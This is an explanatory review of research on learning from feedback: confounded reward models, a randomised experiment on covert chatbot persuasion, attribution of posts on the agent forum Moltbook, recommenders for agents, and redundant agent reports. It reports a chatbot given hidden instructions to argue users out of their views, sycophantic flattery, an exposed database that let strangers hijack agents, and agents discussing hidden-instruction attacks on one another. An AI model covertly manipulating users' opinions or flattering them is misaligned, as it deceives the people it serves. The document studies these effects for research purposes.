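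The two stories differ in how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI system should follow some changes in people's moral judgements and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might be glad to change her mind by studying a subject but object to reaching the same view through subliminal messages. Records of clicks and ratings seldom show how a change came about.

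They don't contain the preferences either. A man who gambles every night may want to gamble, or he may want to stop and keep failing. Both accounts predict the same behaviour. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation can't reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it, unless the observer makes assumptions about what is good for them. In the 2022 method, a fixed rule that links preferences to choices supplies these assumptions. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong rule predicted choices less well in their simulation, so poor predictions give designers some warning. But a rule that predicts the gambler's behaviour perfectly could still be wrong about what he wants.

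Asking the user would help, though the question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

### When the people who ask also judge the answers

Approval can mislead a learning system even if no chatbot has flattered anyone or changed their opinions. Developers often train a *reward model*, which scores answers, on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. These people often wrote the prompt themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a user's aims are then a confounder because they influence both what the user asks and which answer the user prefers.

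Medical experts tend to ask about specialised topics and to like detailed answers full of technical terms. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score jargon highly in answers to specialised questions. The training data contain little evidence of what a worried patient with the same question would prefer, because patients rarely ask it in those words.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage using a dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. The original raters judged answers to the first kind by helpfulness and answers to the second by harmlessness. Other researchers had since added artificial ratings that swapped the two criteria. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the two sets of ratings to control ρ (rho), the probability that the rater's criterion matches the type of prompt. At ρ = 1 they always match, and at ρ = 0.5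 they are unrelated, as if raters received prompts at random.

They trained three reward models and told each one the rater's aim:

- The *base* model takes the aim as one more input, alongside the prompt and the answer.
- The *multihead* model first summarises the text without knowing the aim, then passes the summary to one of two scorers, one for each aim.
- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the summary. Training rewards summaries that defeat this network, which should remove clues about the type of prompt.

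The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred answer. The first figure in each pair is for prompts that didn't match the rater's aim, and the second is for prompts that did. Guessing would score 50%.

| ρ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% / 60.9% | 62.9% / 66.0% | 63.7% / 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% / 62.5% | 60.6% / 67.2% | 62.3% / 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% / 64.2% | 56.3% / 67.9% | 58.9% / 68.4% |
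| 1.0 | 54.9% / 64.1% | 53.8% / 67.9% | 53.5% / 68.4% |

As ρ rises, the models generally get better on matching prompts and worse on the others. If a company tested its reward model on held-out data from its own log, most of the prompts would be matching ones, so the model could appear to improve as the confounding got worse.

The adversarial design helps when there are some mismatched examples, but at ρ = 1, where there are none, it does no better than the others. No design can learn from combinations that never occur, which is also why inverse weighting fails for actions that a system never tried. Even a small share of mismatched examples helps. Increasing it from zero to one in ten raises the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched prompts by 5.4 points, more than half of the gain from fully random prompts.

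Feedback from ordinary use is probably harder to learn from than this, because the logs don't include each user's aims. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If the people who ask for such advice mostly want comfort, their thumbs ratings are weak evidence of what someone who wants a frank opinion would prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and answers to raters at random where possible, asking people to explain their choices, and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. Assigning prompts at random would remove the link between raters' aims and the questions, but it wouldn't stop raters from preferring flattery.

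### Eight weeks of covert argument

A randomised experiment can measure how far a chatbot shifts opinion without modelling anyone's preferences, because a control group provides the baseline. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

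- The covert group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

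The researchers treated one survey question, on paying everyone $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. Eight weeks of covert argument moved votes by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved them by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

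Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation where basic income came up. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also brief, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

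Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but people might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in that group. Shifts in opinion can also last long enough to enter later data. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

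The chatbot argued against each person's view, so supporters and opponents moved in opposite directions. A system that learned from such votes might therefore detect no change in the total.

The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and was a little less willing to keep using it. A difference this small between group averages would not let any one user recognize that something was wrong.

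Velez and colleagues say the covert effect might be smaller in a heated election, because they chose basic income, on which few people have firm views, and paid participants to chat. They say it might also be larger elsewhere, because their instructions were restrained, they didn't train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. The large effect of open persuasion is less surprising. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI systems more persuasive than world championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Outside an experiment, though, open persuasion requires people who are willing to have that conversation.

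The control group also used a chatbot, so any influence that both versions shared cancels out. The experiment therefore estimates what the hidden instructions induced, but not how eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot changed people. The same limit applies to the outside audits that the researchers suggest, in which someone would send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political. This could catch a company changing its instructions, but it would miss a slant present from the start.

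## Moltbook and the question of who was behind the agents' posts

Velez and colleagues knew which chatbots had hidden instructions because they had written the instructions. Outsiders don't know which agents have such instructions on Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. In theory, only agents that use a language model to choose their actions can post there, and people can only watch. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. The suspicion is that people privately told the agents to write such posts. If so, the posts don't show what agents do when left alone.

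### How people could control the agents

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on each other's posts and vote on them, and the votes add up to a reputation score called karma. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that Moltbook gives agents a file with instructions to wait at least four hours between visits. At each visit, called a *heartbeat*, the agent reads what is there and decides whether to post or comment.

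People can influence a post at several points. An owner writes a private file describing the agent's personality and can also tell the agent to post something specific at any time. Moltbook's own file includes suggested topics, such as a task the agent recently helped its human with. A person could also post without an agent by sending the site a simple web request.

An agent would probably have written nearly all of its posts differently without the personality file, so the file induced nearly all of them. Researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether a person prompted particular posts.

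For the first few days, a stranger could also have written an agent's posts. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that a misconfigured database let anyone post as any agent on the site. The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held login keys for 1.5 million agents, and Wiz's researchers were able to edit existing posts. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February.

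The database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But the ratio doesn't show who chose the words, because someone with 88 agents could dictate their posts or let them run by themselves. Gal Nagli of Wiz was more cautious, saying that no one could verify whether a post was written by an agent or a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026).

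Moltbook went offline for two or three days and reset every agent's login key. Later in February it began testing posters with a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people. A person can pass by giving the puzzle to a model, and an agent that solves it may still be posting what its owner dictated.

Moltbook kept running after the scandal. Meta agreed to buy it on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and Moltbook's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. AP's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) reported that Meta hoped the deal would open new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. By June, Moltbook listed 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them as human-verified.

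### Timing as a sign of human prompting

Li tried to detect human prompting from when accounts posted. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can send an instruction at any time. The test uses the *coefficient of variation* (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap.

Suppose one account's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another's are 0.5, 12, 1 and 2.5 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviations are about 0.71 and 4.68 hours. Dividing by the mean gives CoVs of about 0.18 and 1.17. Li classes accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, so these two would fall in opposite groups.

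The data cover the forum's first two weeks and 55,932 accounts, but only 9,838 of them had the five posts that the test requires.

| Timing | CoV | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular ("autonomous") | below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Irregular ("human-influenced") | above 1 | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
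| Fewer than five posts | none | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The figures of 15.3% and 54.8% are therefore shares of the more active accounts, not of all agents or of posts.

An agent can follow its schedule perfectly and still post irregularly, because it may not post at every visit. If it posts with the same probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of its gaps is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of about 0.71, which falls in the "unclear" range. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits.

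Regular timing is also weak evidence that no person was involved. Li acknowledges that someone could schedule prompts to imitate a heartbeat, and a simple script that posts prewritten text would be regular too. The accounts classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that visits at most every four hours and posts once per visit can't post more than six times a day. Many agents may have visited more often than Moltbook's file allowed (Schlicht has spoken of visits about every 30 minutes), or scripts may have done much of the posting.

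Li looked for support in two other possible signs of human involvement, which were the wording of posts (such as sales language or an announcement that a task was complete) and the follower count and username of the X account that owned the agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li interprets this to mean that each measure captures a different aspect of human involvement, which is possible, since a person can put adverts on a schedule. But we would see the same lack of agreement if some of the measures didn't detect human involvement at all. Li had no posts of known origin to test which explanation is right.

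### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. After the reset, owners had to log their agents in again, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall by Li's count. Li takes this as confirmation that humans operate the irregular accounts.

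The result is much less convincing than it looks. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere for irregular accounts. Li also found that regular accounts rose from 9.2% of active accounts just before the shutdown to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Li counts this as confirmation too, because scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and so resumed before people did. The two explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed a new login, an early return shows that somebody was paying attention, but not that this person chose what the agent wrote.

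The shutdown may also have distorted the timing scores. Li removed gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for the gap the shutdown left in accounts' records. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and its record contains 24 of these gaps plus one of 68 hours for the shutdown. Its CoV is about 1.9, so the test would classify this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. (Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the stated start and end are 68 hours apart. With 44 hours the CoV would still be 1.4.) The gap would not affect accounts created after the shutdown, but the first accounts to return had probably posted before it and would look irregular for this reason alone.

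Missing posts could have a similar effect. If a collection omits some of an agent's posts, the gaps between the remaining ones will look longer and less even than they were. Li describes the collection of 226,938 posts, which runs to 10 February, as complete. But *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 356,389 posts on 9 February alone that were automated requests to create or trade units of a Moltbook token. Li completed the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

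### Viral posts and coordinated comments

The same doubts apply to Li's conclusion that people were behind the themes that made headlines. Li found the first post on each of six themes and could score the timing of four of the accounts that wrote them. Three were irregular and one was unclear. But only 15.3% of classified accounts were regular, so four accounts picked at random would also include no regular one about half the time.

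All six themes also became rarer after the shutdown, which Li takes as a sign that they had depended on people. Posts declaring humanity obsolete fell the most, by a factor of 7.2. But posts about "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's suggested topics, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than those about consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency. A theme's decline therefore isn't enough to show that the theme depended on people.

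Tracing individual posts gave clearer answers. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or found that the posts had never existed on the forum. This evidence doesn't depend on any theory of how people time their instructions.

The timing of the posts is another clue to who was behind them. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, a sign that people often triggered the posts. But owners who switch their computers off at night would produce a similar pattern even if they didn't choose what their agents posted.

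Li's evidence of coordination is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the 405,707 that Li had collected by 5 February. They would be about 3.4% of the 3.86 million comments posted over the full two weeks, most of which Li did not collect. Almost all of their comments with a usable timestamp came on 5 February. At least two of the accounts commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do this by chance, so the accounts were almost certainly connected.

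It is less clear how many people ran these accounts. Li attributes them to a single controller, but admits that their comments, which were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, could point to several operators. The case also exposes a weakness in the main test, because Li treats mechanical timing as evidence of human control here but treats regular timing as evidence of autonomy when scoring a single account.

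### Why a single post can't be attributed

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that no detector could determine who was behind a particular post. They call this the *agent attribution problem*. For each post *p*, let *z*ₚ be 0 if the agent produced it autonomously and 1 if a person directed it. An observer sees only the text, its timing, the community, the votes and the replies, together denoted *X*.

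Any post that an agent wrote by itself could also have resulted from its owner privately telling it to write about that subject, in that community's style, at about that time. Both values of *z*ₚ are therefore consistent with the same *X*, and the observer can't determine which is correct. In practice, instructions range from "be helpful" to the exact words of a post. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider only the two extremes, because an observer who can't tell those apart can't make finer distinctions either.

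They state the result as a conjecture, but the construction is persuasive as long as owners' instructions stay private. It rules out certainty about whether a person directed a post, but it still allows a well-founded estimate. Suppose people direct 30% of posts, and 60% of directed posts are adverts, compared with 10% of the rest. Of every 100 posts, 18 are directed adverts and 7 are adverts that agents wrote on their own, so 72% of adverts are directed. Anyone who knew these rates could give a useful probability for each post. But learning them requires a sample of posts of known origin, and Moltbook has no such public sample. Owners could also change their habits once they knew what the observer was looking for.

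Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception, for very fast reactions to unforeseeable events. If an agent responds to such an event sooner than a person could read the news, write an instruction and send it, the agent more likely acted alone. A slow response doesn't show that a person was involved, because agents can be slow too.

Even a fast response rules out only an instruction written after the event. An owner could have told the agent in advance to comment on any news about a certain company. Brach and colleagues found that the median time to the first comment on a Moltbook post was 34 seconds. That leaves a person little time to read the post and write a prompt, but an agent with a standing instruction to comment on every new post would respond just as fast.

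### Whether the two papers conflict

Zerhoudi's team and Li partly address different questions. Li uses many posts to classify an account, while the conjecture from Zerhoudi's team is about a single post. Someone could accept that no particular post can be attributed and still believe that people prompted most of the irregular accounts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues disagree with Li about what timing reveals about the overall ratio of autonomous to directed agents. A person could schedule every post from an account, and the whole forum would look the same if people had privately dictated everything the agents would otherwise have written. Zerhoudi and colleagues accordingly say that behaviour alone can't reveal the ratio, whereas Li estimates it.

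The estimate assumes that people prompt irregularly and autonomous agents post regularly. If so, timing could give at least a rough estimate of the share of human-influenced accounts. But Li's data can't confirm the assumption, and the shutdown doesn't either. The figures of 15.3% and 54.8% are best read as the shares of active accounts whose timing Li measured as regular and irregular.

Researchers could test the assumption directly by running their own agents, prompting a random half by hand and leaving the others to their schedules, then checking how often the timing test classified them correctly. Li recommends controlled studies in which researchers know which agents have human prompts. Such a study would measure how well the test works on owners who aren't trying to evade it.

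### Groups of accounts and the click model

Comparing groups of accounts can still be useful when nobody can tell who was behind their posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues gave 46,872 agents a validation score based on karma, a verified email address, a verified link to an owner, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the ratio of comments to posts. They compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%.

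High-validation agents were active in more communities, 2.31 on average compared with 1.15, and their writing was more varied. They also received more upvotes per post, 2.71 compared with 1.73. The researchers present the upvotes as an independent check on the groups, but karma comes from votes and is part of the validation score, so some of that difference results from how the groups were defined. Until 1 February, the exposed database also made it possible to tamper with votes.

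The low-validation agents posted more regularly. The researchers report an average *burstiness* of −0.329 for them and −0.024 for the high-validation group, where lower numbers mean more even gaps between posts. These averages correspond to CoVs of roughly 0.50 and 0.95 under the usual formula for burstiness, (CoV − 1)/(CoV + 1). Li's test would therefore tend to rate the accounts with the fewest signs of a verified owner as more autonomous. That could be correct, but we would also expect this result if many of them were simple scripts.

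Next, to test what happens when a system learns from both groups, the researchers trained a *position-based click model*, using agents' upvotes in place of clicks. This kind of model predicts the chance of a click by multiplying the chance that a user notices an item by the chance that the item appeals to a user who notices it. If half of users look at the third result and 40% of those users would click on it, the model predicts that 20% of all users will click.

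As low-validation agents replaced high-validation ones in the training data, the model's AUC fell steadily, from 0.640 with no low-validation agents to 0.586 when they made up half of the data. The paper describes this as a loss of 8.5%, but it is more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5.

The experiment shows that the mix of accounts matters, but not that human instructions caused the damage, because the validation score doesn't measure them. An agent may post freely or post only what its owner dictates, whether or not the owner is verified. If the test data resembled the high-validation group, some drop in performance would also be normal, since models usually do worse on a population that differs from their training data. Still, the result is encouraging for a company that wants better training data, because it could filter accounts by their validation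 scores without first finding out who was behind each vote.

For other uses, it may matter less that agents wrote the data. Brach and colleagues trained an open language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. Its score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7% with the heaviest training. Training on an equally large sample of Reddit posts lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop seems to have come from training on forum posts of any kind, not specifically on posts by agents.

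### Posts induced by other agents

Agents read one another's posts, so other agents, as well as owners, could influence what they write. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked mentions of 47 capabilities, from using GitHub to attacking other agents with hidden instructions. If agents picked up these subjects from each other, mentions should cluster in time. To check, the researchers shuffled the mentions' timestamps 1,000 times while keeping the agents and communities the same.

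Mentions of capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, such as automated trading, were far more clustered in time than in the shuffled data. Mentions of harmless capabilities were somewhat more clustered, and the timing of mentions of risky capabilities looked no different from chance.

Clustering fits the idea that agents influence each other, but it has other explanations. Many owners might install the same instructions in the same week or react to a news story at the same time. The flood of token posts on 9 February shows how quickly automated activity can rise, but its timing alone can't establish whether agents copied one another or people started their scripts together. The researchers acknowledge that they would need an experiment to separate agents' influence on each other from shared prompts.

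### Recommending communities to agents

Votes and posts normally help a recommender learn a user's tastes, but it isn't obvious that agents have stable tastes. Daming Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested nine recommenders on ten weeks of Moltbook data. They kept 79,643 agents with at least five posts or comments. They trained the recommenders on the first nine weeks and used them to predict which new communities each agent would join in the tenth.

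The last column gives the average share of an agent's new communities that appeared in the recommender's top ten.

| Recommender | What it uses | Found in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Overlap in membership between communities | 2.36% |
| LightGCN | The network linking agents and communities | 2.36% |
| TopPopular | Total activity in each community | 2.32% |
| SASRec | The order in which agents joined communities | 2.32% |
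| BPR-MF | Hidden patterns of taste (matrix factorisation) | 1.53% |
| UserKNN | The choices of similar agents | 1.52% |
| HybridMF | Matrix factorisation plus the text of posts | 1.31% |
| ContentBased | The text of posts only | 0.56% |
| Random | Nothing | 0.00% |

ItemKNN did best overall, but it was statistically tied with LightGCN, SASRec and a plain list of the most popular communities. Methods that focus on each agent's own tastes did significantly worse. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern held for agents with at least 100 posts or comments. For these agents, matrix factorisation found 0.24% of new communities and ItemKNN found 0.84%.

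Predictions also didn't get worse when the researchers left a gap of up to four weeks between the training data and the test. Predictions about human users usually get worse with such a gap, because people's interests drift. Either the agents' behaviour was more stable than people's, or it depended too little on individual interests for drift to affect the predictions.

A recommender that used only agents' public descriptions of themselves found just 0.11% of new communities, and adding the descriptions to ItemKNN did not consistently improve its results. Many descriptions are short, with a median of 33 characters, and over a third of agents have none. But Feng and colleagues reached a similar result using only descriptions of at least 50 characters. They counted a post or comment as matching its author's description if the two were more alike than 95% of random pairings. Only 5.8% of posts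 and 11.0% of comments matched, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

This doesn't prove that agents lack preferences. An agent might follow its owner's private instructions closely and still seem to ignore its public description. LightGCN also builds a profile of every agent, so its success counts somewhat against the idea that such profiles are useless. Simple methods often do well with human users too. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, notes that complex recommenders frequently fail to beat well-tuned simple ones.

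Daming Li and colleagues didn't run the same test on a comparable human forum. Moltbook also keeps no record of which posts each agent saw. Agents may join popular communities mainly because the site displays their posts most often. If so, the recommender is learning what Moltbook's feed displays. Token posts add another problem, because a script that creates tokens has no interests for a recommender to learn. Feng and colleagues found that these posts made up 57.2% of all posts in the first month.

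### Platforms with both human and agent users

If agents on other sites behave like those on Moltbook, their activity could make it harder for a recommender to learn what people like. Daming Li and colleagues warn that agents' preference for whatever is popular could obscure individual tastes, and that test results could be misleading. Suppose a recommender predicts 30% of people's choices and 5% of agents' choices. If agents are a fifth of users, its overall score is 25%. If they become two fifths, the score falls to 20%, even though people's recommendations haven't changed. A company that didn't know about the agents might then replace the recommender with a worse one.

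They suggest identifying agents and leaving them out of both training and testing. They did not test this on a site with human users, and it would require a reliable way to find the agents. Finding them is easier than solving the problem on Moltbook, because the site only has to determine whether software produced a click, not who instructed the software. Some agents will be identifiable because they use an interface built for them, but others will use an ordinary website as a person would.

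Discarding everything that agents do could also throw away good evidence about people. Sun discusses agents that shop for their owners. Such an agent might ask a store for the laptop under $1,000 with the longest battery life, and that request may reveal more about what the owner wants than months of clicks. Sun expects agents to take over many purchases, while people continue to choose their own entertainment.

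*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify, 2026) argues that delegating a decision to an agent works best when the person can state their preferences in advance, software can check the result and a mistake would do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, but planning a honeymoon does not. By this reasoning, a store could learn more about a customer from an agent's order for printer paper than from the agent's choice of honeymoon hotel, because the agent would have to guess more when choosing the hotel.

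A researcher studying how Moltbook's agents behave by themselves has to remove the effect of their owners' instructions, whereas a store wants to learn from the owner's instructions and remove the effect of the agent's own habits. An agent might buy the cheapest laptop because its owner asked for a "reliable" one and said nothing about weight, or because a seller had written the product data to appeal to software. If the store records only the sale, it will count either purchase as evidence of what the customer likes.

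## Many agent reports that come from one source

An agent's written report is harder to count than its purchase, because several reports can repeat the same evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who each predict that a company will default on its debts. One has read the company's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its main suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all relied on the same credit-rating report. A system that counted votes would treat the two groups alike, although the first deserves much more confidence.

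Software can easily produce many reports from one source. A program that coordinates agents can send one document to ten of them and collect ten reports. The program induced all ten, since they wouldn't exist if it hadn't started the agents. But it would also have induced them if it had sent each agent to a different source. A system that learns from reports therefore has to account for how much new evidence each one contains, as well as what caused it.

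A report is *redundant* if it adds no information about the question given the reports already held. Let Θ (theta) be the unknown answer, such as whether the company will default, *R* the reports a system already has and *Z* a new one. Then *Z* is redundant when

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given". Anyone who has properly accounted for *R* would not change their estimate of the default risk after reading *Z*. Bara calls such a report an *epistemic Sybil*, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. An honest summary can have the same effect without anyone intending to deceive.

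Whether a report is redundant depends on what the system already has. A summary of the credit report adds nothing for a system that holds the full text, but it may be useful to one that has only the bank data. Comparing the wording of reports isn't enough to tell whether they are redundant, because agents can describe the same document in quite different terms or reach the same figure from separate evidence.

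### Why reports alone can't reveal a common source

Suppose default and survival are equally likely beforehand, and each analyst is right 70% of the time. Two analysts predict a default. If the second copied the first, the probability of default stays at 70% after the second report.

If they worked from separate evidence, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Given that they agree, the probability of default is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%.

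The system receives the same two reports in both cases, so a fixed rule has to return the same probability. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 77%, which is wrong by 7.2 percentage points whichever case is true. For analysts with accuracy *p*, the error that no rule can avoid is

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]).

Picking an answer at random doesn't help, because the average error in at least one of the two cases will still be this large. Bara's proof also assumes that the system knows how accurate the analysts are, which it often wouldn't.

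As with owners' instructions on Moltbook, an observer who can't tell whether a particular report is a copy can still make a good estimate by knowing how common copying is. If half of all second reports are copies, two reports that agree have about a 75% probability of being right. The observer could even estimate how common copying is from a long record of paired reports, since exact copies never disagree, while independent analysts with 70% accuracy disagree 42% of the time. But agents that misread a common source will sometimes disagree, and agents with separate sources and similar weaknesses will disagree too rarely, so the observer would have to make assumptions about both.

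### The most that one source can tell

Extra readers can't make up for what a source leaves out. Let *E* be a fixed body of evidence and *Y* all the reports that agents produce from *E* and nothing else. Then

*I*(Θ; *Y*) ≤ *I*(Θ; *E*),

which means that the reports together can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. Someone who already has *E* learns nothing more about Θ from *Y*, so *E* and *Y* together are exactly as informative as *E*. They are also at least as informative as *Y* alone. It follows that *Y* can't be more informative than *E*. If the credit report missed a hidden loan, no number of summaries will reveal it.

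The words "and nothing else" matter when a language model writes the reports. An agent told only to paraphrase a document may correct a mistake in it using knowledge from its training, which makes that knowledge a second source.

The limit applies to all the reports together, so a second report from the same source can still be useful. One agent may misread a table that another reads correctly. Bara represents this by giving the source one error and each reader another:

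*E* = Θ + ε and *R*ᵢ = *E* + ηᵢ.

The source's error ε has variance σ², and each reader's own error ηᵢ has variance ν². Averaging *m* reports reduces the readers' errors but not the source's, so the average has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*m*.

In an invented example, the error in a memo's figure for a company's revenue has a standard deviation of $50 million, and each reader adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The total error then has a standard deviation of about $71 million for a single report, $61 million for the average of two and $52 million for the average of ten. A second report helps considerably, but an eleventh adds almost nothing, and no number of reports can bring the standard deviation below the memo's own $50 million. Equivalently, the *precision* of the average, which is one divided by the variance of its error, cannot exceed 1/σ², where σ is the standard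 deviation of the memo's error.

Another way to express this is to ask how many independent reports would be equally accurate. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. In this model it equals σ²/(σ² + ν²), the source's share of the total error variance. Then *m* reports are worth

*m* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

independent ones. With ten reports and a correlation of 0.7, that is 10/(1 + 0.7 × 9) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As *m* grows the value approaches 1/ρ, so even a million such reports would be worth less than 1.43 independent ones.

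The formula is exact when the errors are normally distributed, have equal variance and are equally correlated. The basic finding is much older than AI agents. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, with upper limits that "tend to be remarkably low". *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) had already found that the result of combining experts' forecasts is quite sensitive to how dependent the experts are.

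### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo stated one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure. The model had to work out the total. On the study's scale, true revenues averaged 500 and varied by about 100. Bara also built an error of about 50 into each memo, so even a perfect reader would usually have been wrong by that much.

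The companies were fictional so that the model couldn't draw on its training. When it saw only a company's name, its guesses were far worse than answering with the average.

Bara compared two main ways of combining the reports. The *naive* method treats every report as independent, and the *source-aware* method applies the shared-source formula to reports on the same memo. Each method gives a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time, and *coverage* is how often it actually does. Bara estimated the size of the errors from 100 companies and tested the methods on 300 others.

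The naive method's coverage fell from 94.0% with one report per company to 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. The extra 31 reports reduced the typical error of the average only from about 96 to 87, but the naive method calculated a drop from 88 to 16, which made its ranges much narrower.

Adding real sources solved the problem. Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of memos they came from. The naive method's coverage rose from 40.0% with one memo to 92.7% with 16, where it matched the source-aware method. The estimates also became more accurate. The typical error was about 23 with 16 memos, compared with 87 for 32 reports on a single memo.

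All the memos were synthetic and required the same kind of sum, and Bara used a single model whose arithmetic was unreliable, so the exact figures may not carry over to real documents or stronger models. But better reading alone wouldn't remove the problem. If a model read every memo perfectly, its 32 reports would all give the same number, and treating them as independent would still give only about 27% coverage by the same formulas.

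### Agents that make the same mistakes

The source-aware method was also somewhat overconfident, with coverage as low as 85.0% for reports on one memo. It assumed that errors in separate readings were independent, but when the model read the same memo repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of 0.719, perhaps because it repeatedly got the same step in the sum wrong.

Writing γ (gamma) for this correlation, the error variance of the average becomes

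σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/*m*.

Repeated reading can reduce only the last term, so the maximum precision falls to 1/(σ² + γν²). With Bara's estimates, the discount formula gives 32 reports on one memo the same weight as about 1.2 independent reports. If the reading errors had been unrelated, the equivalent would have been 2.8.

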